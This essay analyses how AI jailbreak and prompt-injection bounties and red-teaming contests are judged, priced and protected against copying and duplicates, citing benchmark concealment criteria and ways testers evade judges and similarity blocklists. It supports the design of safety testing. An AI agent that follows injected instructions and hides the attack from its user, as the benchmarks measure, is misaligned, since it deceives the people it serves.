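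Money is also only part of what attracts people. Anthropic estimates that the 183 active participants in an earlier bounty on a prototype of its safeguards spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak for a reward of up to $15,000. If one of them had won the full amount, the group would have averaged at most $5 an hour. They may have overestimated their chances or valued the challenge and the experience.

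### Who decides whether a jailbreak worked?

A rerun produces a response, but someone or something still has to judge it. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues used two automated judges. A conventional program compared the agent's commands or clicks with a target pattern to check for the harmful action. A language model scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the reply concealed the attack. The attack passed if every score exceeded 7. The researchers used both judges in 32 of the 41 scenarios, only the program in seven, and only the language model in two.

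Whether an agent's reply concealed the attack is more open to argument than whether the agent issued a particular command, which is close to a matter of fact. Many results depended on the judgment about concealment. Of the attacks that passed the program's check, about 53% on Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed the language model's check, compared with 24% on Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers chose the threshold of 7 based on their experience in earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data, so some attacks may have won or lost because of that choice.

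When pay depends on an automated judge, testers have a reason to look for weaknesses in the judge as well as the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) analysed attempts from the bounty with 183 participants. They concluded that testers tended to attack the weakest part of the setup, which appeared to be the automated grading rather than the safeguards. Dziemian and colleagues hid the attacker's text from their language-model judge, which makes the judge harder to manipulate.

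Organisers also write rules to exclude outputs that only look like successful jailbreaks. Gray Swan's 2025 challenge required the model itself to generate most of the harmful content, so entrants could not supply it themselves and have the model repeat it. Entrants and judges could still disagree about what counts as "most". Mazeika (2023), in *TDC 2023 Update*, proposed removing "mostly" from a similar rule in an earlier red-teaming competition because the organisers had decided it would be too hard to judge fairly.

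Human appeals can correct some judging mistakes. In the 2025 challenge, experts from the British and American government institutes calibrated the AI judges and ruled on appeals, according to Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* later used a stricter AI judge to choose attacks for a benchmark, so some attacks that counted in the competition may not have met the later standard. GSMA, by contrast, made its judging decisions final and reserved the right to change the criteria without notice. Those terms make the advertised prize worth somewhat less to a tester.

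The pay rule determines who loses money when a verdict is wrong. If a sponsor mistakenly accepts a jailbreak at a fixed price, it loses $1,500 and no other tester is affected. In a shared pool, the money comes from the other successful entrants. In a race, the rightful winner may lose the whole prize. Gray Swan dated successful appeals from the original submission, so a late appeal could change who was first, and entrants had to wait for their prizes to be confirmed.

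### Does it work twice?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can succeed once and fail the next time. Dziemian and colleagues reran each attack in their benchmark once on the model it had worked on. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, with similar rates on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL 235B. If the organisers had required one successful rerun before paying, up to half of the benchmark's successful attacks on these models would have earned nothing.

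Participants in that competition saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and 13% of those submissions passed. Seeing the response first means participants send the judges fewer failed attacks, but it also lets a participant repeat a weak attack until it happens to succeed. An attack that works one time in 20 has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 tries. The researchers recommend evaluating each attack several times, although the number of attacks made this impractical in the competition.

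The number of reruns makes a considerable difference. The table gives the chance that an attack passes each of three possible tests:

| How often the attack really works | Must succeed in 1 rerun | Must succeed in at least 5 of 10 | Must succeed in at least 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 3% | Almost 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 60% | 83% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99% | Almost 100% |

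A strict or unreliable check has the same effect on testers as a lower price. In the fixed-price example, the expected payment falls from $300 to below the $200 search cost if more than a third of jailbreaks fail the check. Suppose each jailbreak works 60% of the time. If the check is a single rerun, the tester expects to lose $20. If the jailbreak must succeed in at least five of ten reruns, the tester expects to gain about $50. The extra reruns use some of the sponsor's computing time but make the bounty worth entering.

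OpenAI's public safety bounty requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the top reward is $7,500, for consistently reproducible, high-severity problems with clear recommended fixes. OpenAI may also accept a "partial or probabilistic" exploit if its impact is still high, according to the rules quoted in *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, but the researcher must show that it was not a "one-off fluke".

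The essay argues that the 50% requirement is far too high, because someone seeking help with a weapon may need only one success. If a jailbreak works only 5% of the time, an attacker who can retry freely has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. An attacker who gets only one try per person may be able to target thousands of people. But unreliable attacks are also harder to repair. Five failures in a row are reasonable evidence that a repair has stopped an attack that used to work half the time, but engineers would need about 59 for similar confidence if the attack had worked 5% of the time.

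The 50% requirement therefore makes more sense as a way to keep triage manageable than as a measure of danger. A sponsor could instead post two prices, such as $500 for an attack that works at least 5% of the time and $1,500 for one that works at least 50% of the time. Each tester's pay would still depend only on their own work.

### How serious, how general and how new?

Rerunning a jailbreak doesn't show how much it matters. Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a security researcher claimed to have broken its safety controls. Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass the model's safety classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. Rerunning the prompts would not resolve a disagreement about what counts as a bypass.

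Anthropic later wrote that no agreed framework exists for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and proposed one. Its scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. Quartz (2026) lists the four measures behind such a score: how much capability the attacker gains, how broad that gain is, how easily the attacker could turn the jailbreak into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it.

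A sponsor could attach a fixed price to each level of a scale like this. Discoverability would be the hardest part to judge from a single submission, since the best evidence is how many other testers find the same thing. The other measures depend on expert opinion about what an attacker could do with the model's answers. Testers also can't always demonstrate the harm directly. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* notes that researchers may attack only test accounts they own, so the damage to a real victim has to be inferred.

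Che and Gale's problem returns when the sponsor alone grades severity. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale using an internal rubric and its own discretion, and OpenAI also reserves the right to decide rewards. This can discourage testers even if both companies act fairly, because testers can't check whether a low award reflects a modest finding or the sponsor's reluctance to pay. Publishing the rubric with graded examples would help, as would using outside judges.

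Generality is easier to measure, because a sponsor can count how many forbidden questions the model answers, though the test covers only a sample of them. Anthropic's earlier bounty required detailed answers to all ten of its questions. A jailbreak that works on 90% of all such questions has only a 35% chance of getting all ten answered, assuming the questions are independent. If the price rose with the number of answers, one failure would not forfeit the whole reward. Sponsors also need a policy for near misses. In a later Anthropic challenge with 339 participants, four teams shared $55,000, and one of them had used a "borderline-universal" jailbreak, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

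Deciding whether a submission is new always requires comparing it with other attacks. But testers don't compete with one another if the sponsor compares each submission only with a list of known attacks finalised before the programme opened.

Some programmes already separate checking whether an attack worked from comparing submissions. In its small DEF CON contest, Gray Swan used an automated judge for the check and a human panel to award prizes for qualities such as elegance and creativity. The winner of another DEF CON competition wrote for CSET that its organisers wanted major flaws in a model instead of one-off jailbreaks, and that they gave a grand prize for the best single submission.

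A sponsor could combine a fixed price with a contest in a similar way. In the running example, it might pay $1,100 for every working jailbreak and guarantee another $1,000 for the most serious one. With ten equally able testers, each would expect to gain about $109, and the sponsor would expect to pay about $3,090. The $1,500 fixed price gives similar figures, $100 and $3,000, but the extra prize gives testers a reason to look for serious jailbreaks. More entrants would reduce each tester's chance of winning it, but the $1,100 payment alone would still leave an expected gain of $20.

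## What happens to effort when a successful jailbreak is cheap to copy?

In an all-pay contest, everyone with a chance of winning has to put in effort, even those who lose. A tester who copies a jailbreak, however, can win part of the prize without doing the search that produced it. If enough testers do this, searching stops being worthwhile and there are soon no new jailbreaks to copy. Sponsors can pay only the first finder, limit each person to one account or keep jailbreaks secret, but these defences cause other problems. In theory, secrecy can make testers work harder than openness does, but only when successful testers share the prize, and sharing the prize also makes copying profitable.

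### How many copiers can a finder afford?

Suppose Ana can spend $200 on a search with a 0.2 chance of producing a working jailbreak. Everyone who submits a working jailbreak gets an equal share of a $3,000 prize. If Ana succeeds, m other people get hold of her jailbreak and submit it too. With V for the prize, q for the chance of success and c for the cost of a search, Ana's expected gain is

qV/(m + 1) − c

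Searching is therefore worthwhile only if qV/(m + 1) ≥ c.

| Copiers | Ana's share if she succeeds | Ana's expected gain from searching | Each copier's expected gain if she searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,000 | $400 | – |
| 1 | $1,500 | $100 | $300 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $0 | $200 |
| 3 | $750 | −$50 | $150 |

Ana breaks even with two copiers. If she expects three, she should stop searching, and then the copiers get nothing either. With two copiers, the sponsor expects to pay $600 for $200 worth of searching. In the standard contest model, competition raises total effort to the value of the prize, but here two-thirds of the money goes to people who did no searching.

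A bigger prize doesn't solve this, because it attracts more copiers. If the number of copiers stayed at ten, $11,000 would be enough. But suppose anyone can see Ana's jailbreak and submitting a copy takes $50 worth of time. People will keep copying until each share falls to about $50, which means 60 shares of a $3,000 prize or 220 shares of an $11,000 prize. With either prize, a success earns Ana about $50, so a $200 search earns her about $10 on average. Searching would pay only if a copy cost at least c/q, or $1,000, to make.

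A fixed price protects Ana's reward, but it still gives people a reason to wait for someone else to search. Suppose there are 50 testers, the sponsor pays $1,500 to each one who submits a working jailbreak, and they can all copy whatever anyone finds. The first person to search gains a 20% chance of payment, worth $300. A second searcher adds 16 percentage points to their own chance, worth $240, because they could have copied the first person's success. A third would add only 12.8 points, worth $192, which is less than the search costs. So two people search and 48 wait. The sponsor has a 36% chance of receiving a jailbreak, and if it does, it owes the 50 testers a total of $75,000.

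### Paying only the first finder

Under a first-finder rule, copiers earn nothing if Ana reports before they do and the sponsor recognises their versions as the same flaw. The rule doesn't reduce the average reward for honest testers who are equally fast. If ten of them search independently for one flaw, each can expect $268 before costs, whether the first finder takes the $3,000 or all the finders share it. But the reward is riskier under the first-finder rule. On average two testers succeed, but only one can win, so about 55% of successful testers earn nothing.

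Testers also have a reason to report too soon. According to *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020), the race to report first in software bounties often leads to reports that lack essential details. A second report may be more useful to the company but still count as a duplicate, and some platforms give only non-monetary awards for duplicates. By contrast, teams in ordinary software development encourage people to reproduce one another's bug reports.

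Suppose Ana has a working jailbreak that would earn her $3,000 if she reported it now, but she could first spend the afternoon testing which other requests it works for. If there is a 20% chance that a rival will report the same flaw in the meantime, waiting costs her $600 on average. A bonus for a thorough report would have to be at least $750 to make up for this, because she would collect the $3,750 total only 80% of the time.

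Speed can also depend on factors unrelated to skill. Gray Swan rewarded creativity rather than speed in its DEF CON contest because people got the link from stickers handed out at the conference, and whoever came across one first would have had a head start. In Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, new waves opened at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Saturdays. That is 4 or 5 a.m. on Sunday in Melbourne, where, according to Kahn, the original Arena's top performer worked.

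### False accounts and real friends

A tester can also copy their own jailbreak by opening more accounts. This earns nothing extra under a first-finder rule, but it pays well when successful accounts share a prize. If Ana and Ben each find a jailbreak and split a $3,000 prize, they get $1,500 each. If Ana also submits hers from four false accounts, she collects five of the six shares, or $2,500. Ben can restore his $1,500 by doing the same, but the sponsor must then check ten submissions instead of two.

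Gray Swan prohibits multiple registrations. Without that rule, people could use extra accounts to get around its limit of one scoring break per user on each model-behaviour pair, and someone with ten new accounts could have claimed ten of the $100 prizes for newcomers in 2025. Its ban on automated tools and its $100 minimum payout also made false accounts less attractive. If each break was worth $1, a false account that relied on the shared pools would have needed 100 breaks to reach that minimum.

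It is harder to stop Ana from giving her jailbreak to her friend Dan, who is a real person with his own account. If he submits a copy, he and Ana together collect two of three shares, or $2,000 instead of $1,500. The sponsor might be suspicious of similar wording, but independent testers sometimes write similar attacks, so a strict rule against similarity would punish some of them.

OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme for their name, affiliation and experience, and requires an existing ChatGPT account. These checks make it harder to apply under a fake identity, but they also keep out people who might have found a jailbreak.

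### What secrecy costs

Gray Swan also tries to stop copying by forbidding participants from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after an event ends. The usual penalty is disqualification. The rule applies in its 2025 challenge, its DEF CON contest and its weekly practice arena, the Proving Ground. It matters particularly when latecomers can attempt earlier rounds, as in Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), because a leaked solution then stays useful until the contest ends. In private programmes, sponsors can use contracts instead. Kahn reports that participants in Gray Swan's private arenas sign non-disclosure agreements, and the agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty covered all prompts, responses, findings and communications.

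The drawback of keeping a success secret is that testers may search for a flaw that somebody has already found. Suppose ten testers take turns looking for the same flaw, each with a 0.2 chance of finding it at a cost of $200, and the first finder wins $3,000. If the sponsor announces the first success, the testers make about 4.5 searches on average. If it says nothing and everyone takes a turn, the other 5.5 searches are wasted, at a cost of about $1,100.

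Testers who expect this will hold back. The sixth in line would see only a 33% chance that nobody has won yet, so a search would be worth $197. If everyone knows their place in line, only five people search, and the chance of finding the flaw falls from 89% to 67%. The sponsor could avoid this by announcing that someone has won without showing the jailbreak.

Failures also stay secret, even without a rule requiring it. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, argue that firms don't reveal dead ends because they benefit when competitors pursue them. A tester in a contest has the same reason to keep quiet about an approach that has failed fifty times. Under a fixed price with a limited number of testers, sharing that failure would not reduce the tester's reward, because nobody's reward depends on beating anyone else.

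### When testers hold back their finds

A sponsor can remove the race by dividing the prize equally among everyone who succeeds before a deadline. But then a tester who finds a jailbreak on the first day has no reason to report it before the last day, and the model remains vulnerable in the meantime.

Testers may also hold back a jailbreak until the reward rises. Someone who found a universal jailbreak in June 2026 and kept it until OpenAI raised its biology reward in July could have doubled their payout, provided the jailbreak still worked and nobody else had won. Waiting for a reward to double is worthwhile whenever the chance of losing it in the meantime is below 50%.

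*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) describes a similar problem in patent law. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, if they could document the date. Inventors could therefore delay filing without losing their claim. Every country now favours the first to file, which encourages inventors to file sooner.

A red-teaming platform that logs every attempt could combine the two rules. It could date a jailbreak from the first successful attempt, then give the tester 24 hours to submit a full report. That would leave time for careful writing without letting anyone withhold a jailbreak for weeks. A sponsor can't enforce such a deadline when testers work on their own computers.

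### Should a sponsor announce successes?

Halac and colleagues study a sponsor who wants one success and doesn't know whether success is possible. The sponsor decides how to divide the prize and what to tell contestants about each other's results. If it announces every success immediately, it does best to give the whole prize to the first person to succeed. Immediate announcement is also the best policy for a winner-takes-all contest. But changing both rules, by hiding results until the end and sharing the prize equally, can work better still.

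Suppose, for example, that Ana and Ben have two rounds to look for a jailbreak. There is an 80% chance that one exists. If it does, each attempt has a 75% chance of finding it. An attempt costs $6 and the prize is $40. Ana has failed in the first round and must decide whether to try again.

| Contest | What a second attempt is worth to Ana | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Public winner-takes-all | $3.75 if Ben also failed; nothing if he succeeded | Stops |
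| Public equal sharing | $3.75 if Ben also failed; $15 if he succeeded | Tries again only if Ben succeeded |
| Hidden winner-takes-all | $2.34 | Stops |
| Hidden equal sharing | $7.97 | Tries again |

After failing herself, Ana lowers her estimate of the chance that a jailbreak exists from 80% to 50%. If she learns that Ben failed too, she lowers it to 20% and gives up. If results are hidden, she keeps trying because she sees a 37.5% chance that Ben succeeded. In that case a jailbreak certainly exists, and under equal sharing she could still earn half the prize for finding it.

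The sponsor benefits because Ana also keeps working when Ben has failed, which is when the sponsor needs her effort. The chance that at least one of them succeeds rises from 75% to about 80%. Hiding results doesn't help under winner-takes-all, because if Ben has succeeded there is no money left for Ana.

The full model has N contestants working continuously. If q is the rate at which a contestant succeeds when success is possible, and c is the cost of working for the same period, the best contest depends on how many people could share the prize before searching stopped being worthwhile:

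- **qV/2 < c.** Even two shares are too many, so public winner-takes-all is best.
- **qV/N > c.** Searching would be worthwhile even if everyone succeeded, so hidden equal sharing is best.
- **In between.** The sponsor should share the prize equally and stay silent until n people have succeeded, where n is the largest number for which qV/n ≥ c.

These results cover contests in which an earlier success never earns less than a later one. With V = $3,000, q = 0.2 and c = $200, n is three, so a sponsor with ten testers should make its announcement after the third success. This is the same limit as in the copying example, where Ana could afford to share with two others, but in Halac and colleagues' model the others have paid for their own searches.

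Gray Swan used a kind of cutoff in 2024, when it kept its first arena open until at least ten people had broken every model, but the first person to break a model took its whole bounty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty combined a prize for the first success with a confidentiality agreement. If OpenAI would not have told the other testers about a win, the programme was a hidden winner-takes-all contest, which can never outperform the public version in this contest model.

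### A test with poker chips

Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, tested the two-person version on 56 people at the University of Alaska Anchorage, most of them undergraduates. A success meant drawing a green poker chip from a bag of 20. The prize was $40, and a participant received $6 for each draw they declined. There was a 20% chance that the bag contained no green chips. Otherwise the proportion of green chips was 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on the task. Everyone made choices for all four contests, and a die roll decided which task determined their pay.

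Hidden equal sharing produced the most effort. When 75% of the chips could be green, as in the example of Ana and Ben, people who had failed once were 60 percentage points more likely to try again under hidden sharing than under public winner-takes-all when the other player had also failed. Under public sharing, they were 59 points more likely to try again if the other player had succeeded than if both had failed. Deck and Kimbrough call this copycat behaviour, and it is useless to a sponsor who wants only one success.

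Under winner-takes-all at 75%, people tried again about 43 points more often when results were hidden, although the theory predicted they would do so less often or equally often. When results were hidden, sharing still did better than winner-takes-all, by about 16 points.

Deck and Kimbrough conclude that hidden sharing may be the best choice in more situations than the theory suggests, but their test of the case where theory favours public winner-takes-all was weak. In that case, 25% of the chips could be green, and they found no significant difference between the two designs. With their numbers, a second draw was worth $6.06 under public winner-takes-all and $5.86 under hidden sharing, compared with $6 for declining. Few people would notice a 20-cent difference, so similar behaviour is little evidence that the theory is wrong.

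### Why hidden sharing may not suit jailbreaks

The "copycats" in the laboratory still had to give up $6 for a draw that might fail. Nobody could hand in the other player's green chip as their own. Halac and colleagues likewise assume that every contestant has to succeed independently. They conclude that under hidden sharing, nobody would tell rivals about a success if that meant giving the innovation away. But Ana would gain by giving her jailbreak to Dan if they had agreed to split the proceeds. Hidden sharing therefore looks more suitable for a few vetted testers under contract than for an open arena.

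The sponsor in the model also gets no benefit from a second success. A red-teaming sponsor who wants to find many different flaws would value some of the effort that the model treats as duplication, if it led to a new flaw. The model can't show how often that would happen.

Hiding results has no advantage if everyone already knows that success is possible. In Columbia Business School's *How to Design a Winning Innovation Contest* (2014), Halac gives the example of a drug that might not be feasible with current technology. The feasibility of most jailbreaks is less doubtful. NIST reports that participants in Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection competition found at least one successful attack on each of the 13 models. The argument for hiding results is stronger for a universal jailbreak of a well-defended model, where testers may reasonably wonder whether one exists.

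### Publishing what testers have already found

A list of flaws already reported can save testers a lot of wasted work. Suppose a sponsor pays $1,500 for each new flaw, a search costs $200 and succeeds 20% of the time, and 40% of successes are flaws someone has already reported. A search is then worth $180 on average, less than it costs. If testers know which flaws to avoid, a search is worthwhile when it has at least a 13.3% chance of finding a new one.

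Participants can also copy jailbreak templates from the same list. This does little harm if known flaws earn nothing, but in Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, a published template would have let every reader score on each model-behaviour pair where it still worked.

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, tested the effect of publishing solutions during a computational biology contest on TopCoder. They matched people by skill and randomly assigned them to different disclosure rules. About 700 people signed up for the two-week contest, according to the talk notes *Karim Lakhani on disclosure policies and innovation* (2014).

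According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary, when contestants could see one another's solutions during the contest, they tried fewer approaches and their results improved steadily. When solutions stayed hidden until the end, more people entered and they put in more effort, but much of that effort went into poor approaches. Converging on a good method helped because everyone was trying to improve a score on the same problem. A sponsor looking for many different flaws would benefit more from the wider range of approaches tried when solutions were hidden.

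A sponsor could announce that testers have solved a category of jailbreak, and that it will not pay for that category again, without publishing the prompt. If the category is broad, this could discourage testers from looking for flaws that nobody has found. The 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, for example, cover an average of 320 successful attacks each. But a narrow label, such as "claims that the agent is in a simulation", nearly reveals the jailbreak.

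Testers would also have to trust the sponsor, which could save money by declaring a category solved when it wasn't. To prevent this, the sponsor could publish a digital fingerprint of the winning prompt immediately and the prompt itself later, when anyone could check that the two matched.

Another option is to patch the model first and then publish the full jailbreak. This works best in a standing bounty, because changing the model during a competition would make later scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Testers may keep rediscovering the flaw until the patch is ready. If the patch blocks only the reported wording, readers could adapt the published jailbreak to get around it.

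Patching one company's model also doesn't protect other models that are vulnerable to the same attack. In a contest with several sponsors, publication would have to wait until the slowest sponsor had fixed its model. Gray Swan's 30-day rule avoids an indefinite wait, but if a developer needs longer, participants may publish attacks that still work on its model.

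## Which payment rules reduce duplicates?

A first-finder rule removes the reward for reporting a flaw that someone has already reported. Splitting the reward so that each share shrinks as more people report a flaw gives testers a stronger reason to look for rare flaws, but it still pays people who copy a rare find. Both rules also make it profitable to disguise an old flaw as a new one, so they work only if the sponsor can recognise duplicates. There is little direct evidence from red-teaming, and in two controlled experiments, paying people for novelty made their results worse on average.

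### Same text, similar text or same flaw?

The simplest check finds identical texts by comparing their hashes, or digital fingerprints. LLMail-Inject, Microsoft's competition for attacks on an AI email assistant, received 461,640 submissions over two phases, but these contained only 208,095 different texts (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). The check would have flagged the other 55% of submissions as exact repeats. Many of these repeats were legitimate. Participants tried the same text on several levels, and the organisers let them resubmit it because one of the models responded inconsistently.

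Ignoring spaces, capitals and punctuation would defeat the laziest disguises, but changing one word would still be enough to get through.

Similarity scores can catch light rewording, but the results depend on the threshold. Dziemian and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 and found five templates, three of which had average similarities between 0.83 and 0.85. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) used the same program but displayed only groups averaging more than 0.9. That threshold would have excluded those three templates and 48 of the 117 attacks.

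Both studies also grouped attacks in chains. If A is similar to B and B is similar to C, all three belong to one group, even if A and C have little in common. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the lists of numbers that represent two attacks. A score of 0.8 means an angle of about 37 degrees, so A and C could be 74 degrees apart and score only 0.28. With a threshold of 0.9, A and C would score at least 0.62. Chains help find templates, but a tester who lost money because of a chain could reasonably object.

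A similarity score mostly reflects a text's topic, which may not show how the attack works. The same trick can look new when a tester applies it to a bank transfer instead of a medical record, and different tricks can look alike if testers hide them in the same long document. Testers can also deliberately lower the score by rewriting, translating or padding an attack. Language models make this easy, and one LLMail-Inject team used a model to generate variants of its template.

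For the second phase of LLMail-Inject, the organisers built a blocklist with a separate distance threshold for each known attack. To set the threshold, a program paraphrases the attack many times and measures how far each paraphrase is from the original. With 99 paraphrases and a target of missing no more than 10%, the threshold is the 90th-smallest distance, and the blocklist rejects anything closer to the original than that. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers only paraphrases from the same program, not attacks by people trying to get past the blocklist.

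A developer most needs to know whether one repair would stop both attacks. Code4rena, a platform for security competitions, used a similar principle. According to its *Awarding*, all reports of the same "functional vulnerability" were duplicates, even if they described different ways to exploit it.

With a language model, whether a repair for one submission also stops others depends on how broad the repair is. A sponsor could allow only repairs that make the model refuse at most, say, 1% of harmless requests, then rerun the other submissions several times against the best repair within that limit.

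Even then, the order of the reports can matter. Suppose Ana reports a narrow version of an attack and Ben reports a broad one. A repair for Ben's version may also stop Ana's, while a repair for Ana's doesn't stop Ben's. Ben's report would therefore count as new if it came second, but Ana's would not. One person could collect twice by reporting the narrow version first and the broad one later. Grouping the reports only after the programme closes, using the broadest repair, would prevent this.

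Engineers need time to build repairs, so a sponsor would probably remove exact copies with a hash, use similarity scores to suggest groups, and have people or test repairs settle the cases that affect pay. A hundred submissions make 4,950 pairs. Sorting the submissions into ten groups leaves 45 pairs of groups to compare, plus spot checks within each group.

### One pool and ten flaws

Suppose a sponsor with a $10,000 budget receives 100 valid submissions, each from a different person. The submissions exploit ten equally serious flaws, so 90 are duplicates. Sixty people found the most common flaw and 20 found the next. Two flaws had five finders each, four had two each, and two had one each.

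The table compares four ways to divide the money. Under the discounted split, a flaw's share of the pool shrinks by 10% for each finder after the first, and its finders divide that share equally.

| Number of people who found the flaw | Proportional shares | $1,000 per flaw, split equally | $1,000 per flaw, first finder only | Discounted split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $100 each | $16.67 each | $1,000 for one, nothing for 59 | $0.05 each |
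| 20 | $100 each | $50 each | $1,000 for one, nothing for 19 | $9.58 each |
| 5 | $100 each | $200 each | $1,000 for one, nothing for four | $186 each |
| 2 | $100 each | $500 each | $1,000 for one, nothing for the other | $638 each |
| 1 | $100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,419 |

Under proportional shares, the sponsor spends $8,000 of its $10,000 on the two most common flaws. It spends $2,000 on them under the equal split or the first-finder rule, and about $194 under the discounted split.

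These payment rules can only prevent future duplicates, by changing what testers do next. The following table shows what one more submission would earn if the sponsor kept the pool at $10,000. For example, an eleventh flaw would reduce the payment per flaw from $1,000 to $909.

| Rule | Another report of the most common flaw | A second report of a flaw with one finder | First report of an eleventh flaw |
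|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | $99 | $99 | $99 |
| Equal split per flaw | $16 | $500 | $909 |
| First finder only | $0 | $0 | $909 |
| Discounted split | $0.04 | $648 | $1,242 |

Under proportional shares, a tester has no reason to prefer a new flaw to the 61st report of an old one, and a $200 search for a new flaw isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to succeed. Under the equal split or the first-finder rule, the same search is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least 22%. The discounted split lowers this minimum to about 16%.

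The discounted split also pays the most to someone who copies a rare flaw. The copier receives $648, and the original finder's pay falls from $1,419 to the same amount. Under the equal split, the copier would receive $500. Reducing the pay for common flaws discourages testers from all trying the same obvious approach, but it makes leaked jailbreaks more valuable if few people know about them. A sponsor that uses this rule has to keep submissions secret or refuse to pay for copies.

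Rewards for novelty also increase the temptation to disguise duplicates. Suppose one of the 60 finders of the most common flaw rewords their attack and the sponsor counts it as an eleventh flaw. Their pay rises from five cents to about $1,242 under the discounted split, and from $16.67 to $909 under the equal split. Under proportional shares, they earn nothing extra. If a sponsor can compare only the wording of submissions, a strong novelty bonus may mainly reward people who paraphrase well.

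### The discount used in smart-contract audits

The discounted split comes from contests in which independent researchers look for bugs in smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. If n people report the same bug, each receives

0.9ⁿ⁻¹/n

points, multiplied by a weight for the bug's severity. The contest then divides its prize pool in proportion to points. A lone finder gets 1 point, two finders get 0.45 each and three get 0.27 each. Sherlock's *How to Score Issue Points in a Contest* and CodeHawks' *Payouts* both give this formula. The figures in Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution* also match it, with 10 points for a lone finder of a severe bug, 4.5 each for two finders and 2.7 each for three.

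Code4rena introduced the formula but later replaced 0.9 with 0.85. In one of its examples, a lone finder of a high-risk bug received $4,799, while 19 people who reported another high-risk bug shared about $201. High-risk bugs started at 10 points and medium-risk bugs at 3, so if three people found the same high-risk bug, each earned about 2.4 points, less than a lone finder of a medium-risk bug. The formula encourages testers to look for unusual bugs, but the bugs that many people can find may also be the ones attackers find first.

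The discount does not depend on who reported the bug first. Cantina scores reports equally whenever they arrive during the contest and encourages researchers to take time over them. Code4rena gave a 30% bonus to the report it chose to publish for each bug. In its example with three finders, the chosen report earned $1,040 and the others $800 each. Unlike a first-finder rule, these rules give testers a reason to write a thorough report even when they suspect others have found the same flaw.

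Code4rena also reserved 10% of its main pool for the person or team with the most unique findings. It counted a finding as unique if fewer than five people had reported the bug, but each finding was worth less as the number of finders rose. Another 10% went to whoever had the most valid findings, including duplicates.

Sherlock says the discount is meant to stop people from submitting one finding under several identities. It works when only one person has found the bug, because one account earns 1 point while two accounts earn 0.45 each, or 0.9 in total. But if Ana and Ben both find the bug, each earns 0.45. If Ana then reports it again from a false account, each of the three reports earns 0.27, so her total rises to 0.54 and Ben's falls to 0.27. In the ten-flaw example, Ana's pay would rise from $638 to about $776 and Ben's would fall to $388.

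*The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* (Drastic Watermelon, 2025) works through many combinations and finds that using up to five extra accounts always earns more points under the 0.9 formula if at least one other person has found the bug. The largest gain is about 0.124 points, for instance when someone with two honest rivals goes from one account to three. Changing 0.9 to 0.85 nearly halves the largest gain.

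To see how steep the discount would have to be, let d be the number that replaces 0.9 and m the number of honest people who have also found the bug. One account earns dᵐ/(m + 1), and two accounts together earn 2dᵐ⁺¹/(m + 2). Ignoring the small change in the contest's total points, a second account pays off whenever

d > (m + 2)/(2m + 2)

The limit is 0.75 with one honest rival and approaches 0.5 as the number of rivals grows. To make false accounts unprofitable in every case, a platform would have to halve a bug's total value for each additional finder. This would heavily penalize honest people for bad luck, since two who found the same bug would get only a quarter of a point each.

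Uncertainty about rivals deters some cheating. Suppose Ana thinks that either nobody or one other person has found her bug. Under the 0.9 formula, a false account gains her 0.09 points if she has a rival and loses her 0.1 if she doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if she thinks a rival is at least 53% likely. Under the 0.85 formula, the threshold is 73%. Drastic Watermelon warns that some platforms reveal this information by judging reports while the contest is still running. Someone who learns that a bug already has three reports can safely add two more from false accounts. An AI red-teaming platform could still tell participants immediately whether an attack worked, but it should not reveal how many others have used the same flaw until submissions close.

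Small changes to the formula can have large effects. A newer page from Cantina gives the same worked figures but prints a different formula, in which each of n finders receives 1/(1 + 0.8(n − 1)) of the full points. This would give two finders 5.6 points each for a severe bug, not the 4.5 in the example. If Cantina used the printed formula, a lone finder could increase their score by 11% by submitting the same bug from a second account.

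Nethermind's *Reward Distribution*, which covers competitions between AI agents, reduces the weight of a severe finding by one for each duplicate, from 16 to a minimum of 4. In the ten-flaw example, the flaw with 60 finders would pay $323 in total, compared with less than $3 under the 0.9 formula, though each finder would still get only about $5 if they split it equally. With this minimum, a serious flaw keeps some value even if everyone expects others to report it.

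The platforms explain why they use these formulas, but they don't compare duplicate rates with and without them. Audit contests are also becoming less common, though this doesn't show that the discount failed. Code4rena announced in May 2026 that it would close, according to ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Clients After Platform Shutdown*. Sherlock has replaced its contests with a service in which an AI judging system filters reports and merges duplicates.

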